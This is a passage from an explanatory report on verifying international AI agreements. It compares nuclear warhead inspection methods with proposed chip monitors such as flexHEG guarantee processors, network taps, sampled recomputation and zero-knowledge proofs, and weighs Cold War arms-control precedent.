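| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube added, or one removed | 133 and 88 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
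| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The matching object looked flat and the larger changes were obvious, but the last change was less clear. If the parties had agreed to reject only results with a probability below 1%, to avoid false accusations, the object with that change would have passed. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter test or more measurements in such cases.

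They also calculated a host's chance of getting away with nine fakes and one genuine reference. Its best plan is to bring nine preloads that suit the fakes and one that suits the reference. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of pairing them all as the host hopes. If a wrong pairing still passes 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping detection is at most

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%

A second, independent round would reduce this to about 4%.

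The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. A real inspection would need several energies and angles, since two different objects can cast the same shadow from one direction. The detectors contain no electronics, but the researchers counted the bubbles with a commercial camera system and its software, then checked the results by eye on large prints. The protocol assumes that the inspector sees only the bubble counts and can't measure the slight radioactivity that the neutrons leave in the detectors.

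In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia review the 2014 proposal and stress that the method only shows that objects are alike. Without a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts, the host could present identical empty containers and pass every test. The reference also has to be present at every inspection, so someone has to guard it in between, whereas an ordinary template system needs only the recorded measurement.

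The secrecy could also fail. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the preload alone, and the inspector could work out the reference pattern from it. A slightly misaligned warhead would leave faint edges in the pattern, which might become clear over many inspections. Inspectors would also want proof that the system rejects fakes, but rejecting one reveals part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing the contents of all the detectors before counting, which would remove the pattern, but they aren't sure the remaining statistics would be harmless.

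They are more positive about letting the inspector choose at the last minute which detectors to use with which object. This could work with other kinds of instrument, and it means the inspector relies less on authenticating every component. Researchers have kept looking for alternatives to the bubble detectors. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, from 2019, describes a method that relies on different isotopes absorbing neutrons of different energies.

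A zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part, because a transcript of the exchange could be forged. This is useful for proving one's identity online but is a drawback in a treaty. Marleau and colleagues point out that other states may want evidence that the host and the inspector did not fake the result together. Flat rows of bubbles would not provide that evidence, since anyone with a neutron source can make them without a warhead.

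## Proposals for AI hardware that both sides could trust

Inspectors can measure a stationary warhead in minutes or hours, but a monitor in B's data center would have to follow secret calculations for months while B kept using the chips. The most detailed proposal for such a monitor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues set out in 2025. It works like an information barrier attached to every accelerator, with access to everything the chip does, but it releases only an agreed claim.

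### An open processor beside a closed accelerator

A flexHEG puts a small computer, the guarantee processor, inside the same secure enclosure as the accelerator. In the preferred version, all data and instructions going to or from the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock.

The guarantee processor's design would be fully open, but the accelerator's could stay proprietary. This is a large but realistic concession, since Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of its best chip. The accelerator doesn't have to be trusted, because the guarantee processor can repeat a small, randomly chosen part of a calculation and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as fast as one of the 192 identical computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's total speed.

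One proposal is to start with the network interface controller, the card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Data from other machines already passes through this card, and companies other than the accelerator's maker can build one, as Amazon does. A guarantee processor inside the accelerator would be harder to bypass, but Nvidia or a competitor would have to put it there.

The guarantee processors also encrypt the traffic between accelerators so that only chips on a declared list can read it. This stops B from secretly connecting undeclared chips to a declared cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network and about 3% for the much faster links between neighboring chips.

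### From a rule to a signed result

Suppose that A and B want to check their rule that no model may take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count operations across a cluster, and for this rule it would work roughly as follows:

1. A and B write the rule as a program that anyone can read, and both sign it. The guarantee processors accept a new program only if enough of the states named in advance have signed it.
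2. B turns the accelerators off for long enough to clear their memory, then turns them on again. Each guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. During training, each guarantee processor counts its own accelerator's operations.
4. When an accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every accelerator that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
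5. The receiving processor merges this log with its own. If an accelerator appears in both, it keeps the higher count.
6. When B exports the finished model, a guarantee processor adds up the counts, compares the total with 10²⁶, and signs a certificate with the answer.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, it gets the correct total, 3,000. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that accelerators normally exchange.

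B might try to cheat by training a model to just below the limit, saving it, and loading it, disguised as ordinary data, into a supposedly new training run. The guarantee processor therefore records a digest of everything that enters the cluster. B must either have an auditor confirm that the data is what B claims, or show that the data is at least, say, three months old. With a three-month delay, B would need ten runs and more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

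The certificate is reliable only if the count in step 3 is accurate. The guarantee processor might take the count from the accelerator's own performance counters, from the instructions it receives, or from its power use, and a rigged accelerator could falsify at least the performance counters. A more robust method is to log every operation and recheck a random sample, but with 100,000 accelerators the full log would grow by about a gigabyte a second. Petrie and Aarne think this method needs substantial research. The count also misses work that leaves no trace in the data, such as failed attempts to generate training examples that B throws away.

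### What the owner must be able to rely on

Davidad's definition of a flexHEG requires the device to protect its owner. A device that secretly copied B's models for A would not meet that definition, even if it counted operations perfectly.

A physical barrier is more convincing here than a promise about future updates, so Davidad wants even location checks to work over a one-way link. Satellites could broadcast signed signals, which the device could use to work out its location without sending anything. Petrie and colleagues similarly keep the mechanism that disables the chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

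Updates also create a form of control that isn't hidden. To make sure everyone installs new rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that an accelerator could stop working unless its guarantee processor installs an update every three months or so. Davidad wants the option of new rules every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency. But if updates need A's signature, A could stop B's data centers by withholding it, and the shorter the interval, the sooner they would stop.

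Petrie and Aarne consider a baseline, a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke. B's accelerators might slow down without a valid update but would never stop. But if someone finds a security flaw in the baseline, nobody can repair it without the owner's cooperation.

A and B can avoid most of this trouble if they want only reports. B could then choose when to install an update, because each certificate would show which version of the rules it was based on. A could reject certificates based on an old version, but it couldn't turn anything off.

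### Vet a design, share one or combine two

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard that uses existing technology and is merely better than nothing. They consider three approaches for a permanent standard.

The body could vet an existing design. This seems quick and cheap, but a commercial security module is often tied closely to its maker's other proprietary systems. Its designers probably had weaker attackers in mind and rushed to release the next chip, and most buyers can't judge its security. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid much of this trouble, although a suspicious state may still worry about a subtle weakness introduced before it joined the review.

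The states could instead design new hardware together and agree on the reasons for each choice as they went. This would presumably take longer than adapting an existing design.

If the states can't cooperate that closely, rival blocs could each supply an overlapping part of the same device, so that each bloc needs to trust only its own part. This works best with two blocs, because each additional one adds hardware and possible disagreements.

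The three approaches suit different components:

| Component | Most suitable approach | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Vet an existing design | Reviewers can read all of it and prove some of its properties |
| Processor logic | Vet an existing open design and adapt it | The circuit description is also a text that reviewers can analyze |
| Finished processor chip | Use one from each bloc | Neither bloc can check every chip that the other makes |
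| Enclosure | Design a new one together, or put one bloc's inside the other's | Nobody can prove that a casing works, and existing ones may be too weak |

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) as a cheaper way to reduce distrust of the finished chip. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the user sets up after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to compare with a drawing. Users can also arrange the same function on it in many different ways, so a factory that wanted to sabotage the guarantee processor would have trouble knowing which part of the chip to alter.

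### Two processors that must agree

In the two-bloc design, A and B each build a guarantee processor to the same public specification. Both processors receive the same data. The device releases a result only if their outputs match, and otherwise locks down.

An illustration shows what this gains and what it costs. Suppose that each processor independently has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor that an attacker can use. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured such a probability. A false result needs a backdoor in both processors:

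0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

A backdoor in either one is enough to force a disagreement, and so a stoppage:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority. An attacker would then need two backdoors for either purpose:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

| Arrangement | Chance that a false result is possible | Chance that a forced stoppage is possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
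| One processor | 5% | 5% |
| Two that must match | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three, with a majority vote | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The third processor looks like a bargain, but someone has to make it. If A's ally does, B will expect to be outvoted.

The calculation also treats backdoors as accidents that could happen to anyone, but the manufacturer is the most likely party to have one. A should assume that B completely controls the processor B built. B can then produce a false result if it can also defeat A's processor, which has a 5% chance in this example. A is therefore no better protected than it would be with its own processor alone. The pair benefits B, which gets the same protection against false accusations and can use its processor to block any message from A's processor that contains more than it should.

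The risk of a stoppage looks worse from this perspective, because A could build its processor to start disagreeing on a preset date, without sending a signal into B's data center. B would be installing a possible off switch in every accelerator. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that using several processors may increase the risk of sabotage by a single compromised one.

The response to a disagreement is therefore as important as the comparison itself. In a system that only reports, the device could withhold its certificate and leave the accelerator running. A would lose its evidence for that period, and B would have to explain the gap. Some gaps would result from harmless faults. If each of 100,000 devices had one such fault every ten years, the data center would have about 27 a day, so A and B would need an agreed way to replace and examine failed devices.

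In a system that enforces a limit, a disagreement could trigger a fallback rule, such as running at reduced speed. If the fallback is looser than the normal rule, B can escape the normal rule by causing disagreements. If the fallback is very strict, A can cripple B's data center the same way.

The two processors may also share weaknesses. Both blocs would work from the same specification, and they might use the same design tools or copy the same open code. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared tool has put the same backdoor into both. The chance of a false result rises from 0.25% to

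0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 1.25%

or five times as much. Separate teams with separate tools would reduce this risk, though their processors would probably disagree by accident more often.

A third state, C, can trust the pair if it believes A and B won't collude. That belief may be reasonable while A and B are rivals, but they could share an interest in exceeding a limit they impose on everyone else. C's best protection would be to supply its own processor or have its experts test the devices.

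Everyone must still trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. The circuit could be very simple, which would make it much easier to check than a processor. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of connecting the processors for later work. These are not trivial, because even processors that have not been tampered with will produce matching outputs only if they receive identical data and round their answers in the same way. Aarne and Petrie think a cost increase from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price would be tolerable.

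### Recording traffic at the wall

Other researchers want to leave the accelerators alone and put the monitoring equipment on the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a network tap on every cable that carries information into or out of a cluster. Each tap copies the traffic as it passes and calculates a digest, which A receives instead of the traffic itself.

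In the design described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, B then stores the original data. Later, A picks some of the digests at random, and B has to enter the matching data into a secure evaluation environment. B can't substitute more innocent data, because it wouldn't match the digest. The environment checks the data and releases only a report in a format that both states agreed on in advance.

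The part that touches B's cables can be as simple as an optical splitter, which divides a beam of light and has no processor to rig. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that companies already sell splitters in volume, and that stock traders use taps made with FPGAs. *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post that presents Cankaya's draft proposal as a "Glass Perimeter", argues that even adversaries with no trust in each other could make a deal. The post compares this with Cold War nuclear agreements.

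Each state can calculate the digests on a processor it trusts. A copy of the light could go to each state's processor, and a digest could leave the building only if the two processors' results match. A digest has one correct value, so A's processor cannot hide extra data in it. However, A's processor receives B's traffic, so B would have to keep that processor in a sealed room and prevent A from taking it back.

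If the processors disagree here, B's data center keeps running, because the splitter doesn't interrupt the original beam. A loses some evidence and has no way to shut the data center down. For B, this is a considerable advantage over a guarantee processor that can block the accelerator.

A passive tap can't prevent secret messages, though. Cankaya notes that they could be hidden in the timing of the traffic, its electrical or optical form, or unused fields in a message. An active device could clean up the traffic before passing it on, much as B might retransmit a seismic report on a fixed schedule. Cankaya expects this to cause less disruption on links to the outside world than on links between accelerators, where speed matters more.

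### Repeating a sample of the work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers a similar scheme. The scheme would need simple verification hardware in ordinary data centers and a separate, mutually verified data center that can run calculations without revealing the data. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the report concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. It rates the prospects for mobile devices, such as autonomous weapons, as much worse.

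The second, shared data center repeats a sample of the work. Suppose B claims that a cluster answered users' questions with an approved model. The shared data center runs the approved model on the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If B had secretly swapped in a more powerful model, the answers wouldn't match.

It could be quite small. To repeat one calculation in 10,000 from a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, it would need about ten similar accelerators, or 20 if A and B each supplied a set. The sample doesn't have to be large to catch widespread cheating. If B has falsified 1% of its records, and A checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

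1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With so few machines, A and B could take apart many spare chips, watch the building around the clock, and use slow, old-fashioned components where possible. They could also run every calculation on two sets of chips and compare the results. A mismatch would delay a check but wouldn't stop B's business.

However, the facility would hold highly sensitive secrets, because it needs B's entire model to repeat even one answer. Even a few rigged chips there could be a serious risk, so B would probably insist on keeping or destroying the equipment afterwards, much as a host does with the instrument used to inspect a warhead.

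Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because accelerators round their numbers and the result can change slightly when they add the same numbers in a different order. A and B would have to allow small differences, and a rigged system could hide information within the permitted range, as a seismometer could in the last digits of its readings.

A matching sample shows that B did the declared work, but B could have done other work too. For example, it could answer questions with 60,000 accelerators and secretly train a model on the other 40,000. A therefore has to compare the declared work with what the whole cluster could have done in that time. The secret model would be of little use until B moved it out of the building or used it to answer questions. The taps would record it if it left by cable, but someone could carry it out on a disk, so the scheme also needs guards and cameras.

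For reasons like these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining evidence from six layers: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors that measure things such as power use, and three methods that rely on people, including protection for whistleblowers. To keep a violation secret, B would have to defeat enough of these layers at once. According to the paper, many of the technologies did not exist yet, or no one had seriously tried to break them.

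### Proof without a shared data center

A and B might eventually not need the shared facility. B's computers would instead produce a zero-knowledge proof that a training run followed the rule. Many modern digital proofs of this kind are files that anyone can check, so State C could check the same evidence. It can't do this with the flat rows of bubbles from a warhead inspection.

The main obstacle is that producing such a proof normally takes far more computation than the original task. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that such proofs are feasible in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more cautious. It relies on repeated calculation and physical monitoring for now, with zero-knowledge proofs to take over "if and when they become viable". A proof about one training run would not reveal a run that B never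 declared, so A would still need to know what all the chips were doing.

### What people have built

The most mature technology comes from chip vendors. Besides attestation, they offer confidential computing. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes how confidential computing can show which code is running in a protected part of the chip. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's version was in early access and worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using this kind of technology to produce signed records of how a model was trained.

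The start-up Lucid Computing is also building on attestation to check where chips are and how their owners use them. Such pilots can show that the software works on ordinary data-center equipment, but both states would still have to trust the vendor.

A joint demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic came closer to mutual verification. The parties ran code that each could inspect beforehand. Lawfare explains that one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the code, data and result are the right ones without seeing the data. But the organizations were from friendly countries and wanted the demonstration to succeed, and none had a state's resources to attack it.

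Engineers have also used real accelerators to test limits on the speed of connections between chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which these limits distinguished training from answering users' questions. It also describes a 2026 prototype by the engineering company Amodo, which uses data processing units, a type of programmable network card, to apply the limit to a tray of accelerators.

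These results are encouraging because the rule is simple and reveals almost nothing about B's work. They show that the limit affects the two activities differently, but not whether B could remove it. A network card is also a computer, so A and B would have to inspect it like any other. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works for today's methods may be too loose in a few years.

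There is less to report on the other designs. One flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution, which is only a small part of what a guarantee processor should do. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop that discussed small demonstrations of network taps using off-the-shelf parts. Participants compared programmable network cards, which are easier to use, with FPGAs, which are more secure.

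A full flexHEG would take longer. Petrie and Aarne propose a project costing between $10 million and $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor. In 2025 they hoped to have devices ready by 2027, in time for a wave of data-center construction, though they estimated that the work would take two to four years if the parts fit existing accelerators easily. If manufacturers have to build the mechanism into new accelerators, it could take about four to eight years for those chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development.

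Funding may become easier to find. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

### The designs compared

| Design | What must be open | Who must build it | What stays secret | Readiness in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
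| Vendor attestation | The method for checking signatures | The chip's vendor | The chip's design, its keys and the host's work | On sale, but both states must trust the vendor |
| FlexHEG with one shared design | The guarantee processor, its software, the enclosure and the reasons for each choice | Factories that both states can watch | Keys, the host's work and the accelerator's design | Some open components and a partial prototype |
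| Two-bloc flexHEG | The common specification and the comparison circuit | Each bloc makes a processor and a layer of the enclosure | Keys, the host's work and perhaps each bloc's own design | A proposal on paper |
| Limits on connections | The limit and the network card's design and software | A network-card maker that both states can inspect | Nearly all of the host's work | Experiments and an early prototype |
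| Taps and repeated calculation | The splitters, the digest method and the rules for sampling | Each state supplies its own processors, and both secure the shared facility | The traffic and the model, except inside the facility | Parts on sale, but no complete system |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The rule and the proof method | Each state can write its own checker | The model, the data and the training method | Research |

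The two-bloc flexHEG could keep the most hardware secret, because each bloc relies on its own processor and doesn't need to understand the other's. But it also creates the greatest risk that one state will disable the other's chips. Taps and repeated calculation seem better for an agreement that needs only reports. They require no changes to the accelerators, and in most failures A would lose some evidence but B would still have its data center. If the states want the chips themselves to block violations, they need something like a flexHEG, because a passive tap can't block anything.

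### Research that rivals could share

In November 2026, American, Chinese and British researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on checking AI agreements. They first ask how to turn a general goal, such as "train AI responsibly", into a concrete claim that someone can check, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train". They then discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

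In these terms, inspections and whistleblower programs would count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as the proof-based approach, and monitored chips and cables as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues treat the three as complementary. That fits the technical problem, since a proof covers only the work B declares, a tap covers only the cables someone has found, and an inspector can look for undeclared machines but can't follow billions of calculations.

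Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and the researchers want more testing and more contact with governments and industry before anyone settles on a practical arrangement. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can discuss the same technical options in public, though it is not an agreement between governments. Such discussion would be difficult if a design depended on one side's secrets.

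Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification mechanisms as a suitable subject for cooperation. One reason is that much of the work can use public components and artificial data. Teams from A and B could each build a tap to the same specification, feed it the same made-up traffic, and try to break the other's version without exposing a real model.

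## How far the arms-control record carries over to AI chips

Supporters of AI verification often point to Cold War arms control. Their argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Rival states have accepted shared measuring equipment before.
2. Checking AI chips is similar enough to what that equipment did.
3. Equipment for AI can be ready in time.
4. States will want the result enough to sign.

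The historical record supports the first premise best, but only for simple equipment. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and better hardware can do little to change that.

### The sensor at the factory gate

The best evidence for the first premise is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, to check that no banned SS-20 left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory also made permitted missiles, which the Soviet Union didn't want the Americans to study. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details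 of the permitted ones.

So two rivals accepted equipment that revealed limited information about a secret object, although no treaty has used an information barrier on warheads. But the sensor examined one missile at a time, at a gate where both sides could watch. Even so, the two sides disagreed in March 1990 about how to operate it, and Soviet officials sent some missiles out unscanned before the two sides settled the dispute.

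Rival states have usually preferred to do the checking themselves. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. In 58 of the 61 bilateral ones, the parties inspected each other directly. But institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, which investigate a suspected violation. States A and B might therefore do the routine checks themselves but want an outside body to investigate accusations, when state C has to decide whom to believe.

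Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg draw a much more pessimistic lesson from the same history in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They point out that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviet Union had a very poor record of compliance. But by their own account, the other parties knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond. Coe and Vaynman found that even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that the Allied inspections had worked. Versailles is therefore good evidence that detecting violations is useless unless the other parties respond, but it does little to show that inspectors can't detect cheating.

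### Why close inspection can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even though arms races cost both sides so much, because inspectors who see enough to expose cheating may also learn how to attack the host. Fear of cheating alone can't explain the rarity, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

Their model has a state A that monitors and a state B that might secretly arm. (In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.) B must first prefer complying to cheating. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the condition is

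[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. G is B's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. S is the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses S if A detects the effort, and also if the effort succeeds, because A always finds out about a success.

As an invented example, let λ be 10%, S be 10 and k be 1. A then needs a 44% chance of detection if G is 60, and an 89% chance if G is 100. An AI system that could decide a war would belong in the second case.

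The other condition limits openness. If monitoring reveals too much, A will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, so B will refuse the agreement. Suppose ordinary inspections with an 89% chance of detection would expose B's weak points, and B can safely allow only enough access for a 60% chance. The two states then reach no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

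Iraq in the 1990s shows how this can go wrong. Coe and Vaynman say that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

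In the early 1980s, the United States proposed INF inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed less access. The sensor at the gate helped because it raised the chance of detection without exposing much else.

### What private measurement would change

A privacy-preserving chip would serve the same purpose in a data center as that sensor did in the factory. If the chip reveals only that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, B may be able to accept monitoring that gives A an 89% chance of catching a violation. Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument about a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a state has complied. They warn that the monitor might be biased or that a spy might penetrate it. Similarly, a chip's meter might be rigged, or the chip might contain a backdoor.

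In the model, if monitoring exposed nothing useful to A, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With good enough monitoring, A would see B start to cheat and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. This partly answers people who oppose any agreement because China would want to cheat. But it assumes that A would respond, which the Versailles example gives some reason to doubt.

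Private measurement would not help if B can't rule out a backdoor, because B would have to assume that the device exposes everything, and the ceiling would stay where it was. The device also would not help A find undeclared chips, which might be on a military base among unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think opening those bases would have put Iran at risk, because the United States could have used the visits to choose targets.

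Sometimes a state wants to keep secret the same information that an agreed inspection would reveal. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. Similarly, if an honest report showed that B had trained nothing close to the limit, A could infer that B was far behind.

Secret tests create another difficulty. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that an inspector may need to hide the test questions so that the host can't train a model to pass them. B would then be running tests it hadn't seen, and would want proof that the answers couldn't reveal its secrets to A. Counting operations avoids this problem because the rule can be public.

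### Daley's three warnings

In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The first of his three warnings is Coe and Vaynman's point that evidence of compliance tends to reveal secrets too.

He also warns that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Even a series of accurate totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if A combined them with satellite images and hiring records. A could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI, so B has to consider what A may eventually learn from them as well as what A can learn today.

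The third warning is that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from seismologists.

These problems can make each other worse. If B withholds data for fear of spying, A becomes less certain that B is complying. Opponents of the agreement in A can then demand more intrusive checks, which makes B more worried about spying. Daley wants designers to test how much their equipment leaks over repeated use, and to let the host check what the inspector collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether AI chip monitoring can achieve it against a state.

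Less frequent reports would leak less information, but if B reported only every three months, it might finish training a model and copy it before A learned of a violation.

### A small device is much closer to the precedent

The second premise depends on what the two states have to trust. The 6502 processor that Kütt and Glaser used to compare radioactive objects has 4,237 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion, according to the company, which is about 49 million times as many. Caliptra, the open root of trust, falls in between, with 1.64 million logic gates, or roughly 6.6 million transistors at four per gate, excluding memory.

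At one second per transistor, an examiner would need 71 minutes to check the 6502, about 76 days for a circuit the size of Caliptra's, and about 6,600 years for the accelerator. Software can compare circuits much faster, and much of an accelerator consists of repeated blocks. The repetition helps an examiner read the design, but it helps much less in checking that nobody has altered one block on one chip.

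| | Nuclear weapons | AI with a small checking device | AI if both states must trust the whole accelerator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors to trust | 4,237 in the experimental system | About 6.6 million, if it is the size of Caliptra | 208 billion |
| Objects to check | Up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side under New START | 100,000 accelerators in B's data center | 100,000 accelerators in B's data center |
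| Pace of change | Decades | One design could serve several generations of accelerator | A new generation about every year |
| Commercial secrets | Few | The host's models | The host's models and the chipmaker's design |
| Civilian use of what is checked | None | Most of the work | Most of the work |

B's one data center has about 65 accelerators for every deployed warhead that New START allowed each side. The gap is far larger worldwide. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors in the previous four quarters. Most of the proposed devices would also have to stay in the host's building for years, and the closest precedent for that is the sealed seismic station.

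Besides being easier to check, a small device could stay in use while the accelerators changed, and both states could attach it to chips from different makers. This could matter because China, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy and is trying to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China would have as much reason as Nvidia to protect its designs. Someone would still have to adapt the device to each new accelerator, and both states would have to check the connection again.

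Arms control offers almost no support for trusting the whole accelerator, because rivals have never jointly approved anything nearly so complex. A two-year review would also finish after the next generation had gone on sale. Supporters have a good reply, which is that their designs don't require anyone to trust the accelerator, but that reply relies on the small device.

### Counting operations and judging their purpose

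Civilian use is a more serious difference than size. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. Dodge and Hochberg call AI arms control a category error. They say one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory", and that neither model weights nor hours of chip use suit inspections or ceilings. They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

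They are right that a count of operations can't show what a model is for, so an agreement to ban dangerous uses would need much more than that count. But they dismiss limits on computation itself too quickly, because a chip's operations can be counted whatever their purpose. They also want strict export controls on chips, including those that foreign customers rent through the cloud. Enforcing those controls would require much of the same information about where chips are and who is using them as verifying a limit on computation would.

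Daley raises a better objection to a limit on operations, which is that it could stop working as A and B intended even if the meter were accurate. Better algorithms may let B train a dangerous model with less computation, and some models gain abilities by using more computation after training, when they answer a question. Daley would use the count as a warning and revise the rules as the technology changed.

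### Whether it can be ready in time

Progress in verification has sometimes been slow even with simple instruments. According to Daley, an international group of scientists worked for two decades on ideas for monitoring the nuclear test ban. Their work is also somewhat encouraging, because they did their testing before governments had agreed on a treaty. Daley wants a similar but faster effort for AI, perhaps starting with exercises that countries run separately.

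Harack is the most optimistic of these writers. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to begin checking commercial AI now, and that a more complete system would take a few years. He also says code could be better than human inspectors, because people remember what they see, while both sides can examine a program before it runs and confirm that it keeps only the result.

He concedes that relying on today's confidential computing against the great powers might be foolhardy, so his optimism about the next few years depends on hardware that is still mostly in research. The claim that states could start with low-risk checks is much better supported.

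Staffing could also cause delays. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors at the main nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also say that the 1997 procedures for chemical weapons inspection still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its procedures constantly while losing staff to the companies it inspected.

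Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key parts of the chip industry will last only another five to ten years. They use these estimates to argue for tighter export controls, but a treaty that relied on watching a few factories would face the same deadline.

### Trust, verification and the wish to win

In September 2026 David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, rejected the comparison with Cold War arms control, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He said it would be impossible to check whether China honored any AI commitment, and that China had already rejected slowing down.

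The first of these is a technical claim, and it is too broad. Inspectors could fairly easily check a promise to keep certain chips at a declared site by visiting and counting them. Sacks has a stronger case on the harder commitments, because nobody can currently show that a monitoring device would keep working against Chinese or American engineers with months of access to it. He and Harack may disagree less about today's equipment than about what a few years of work could produce.

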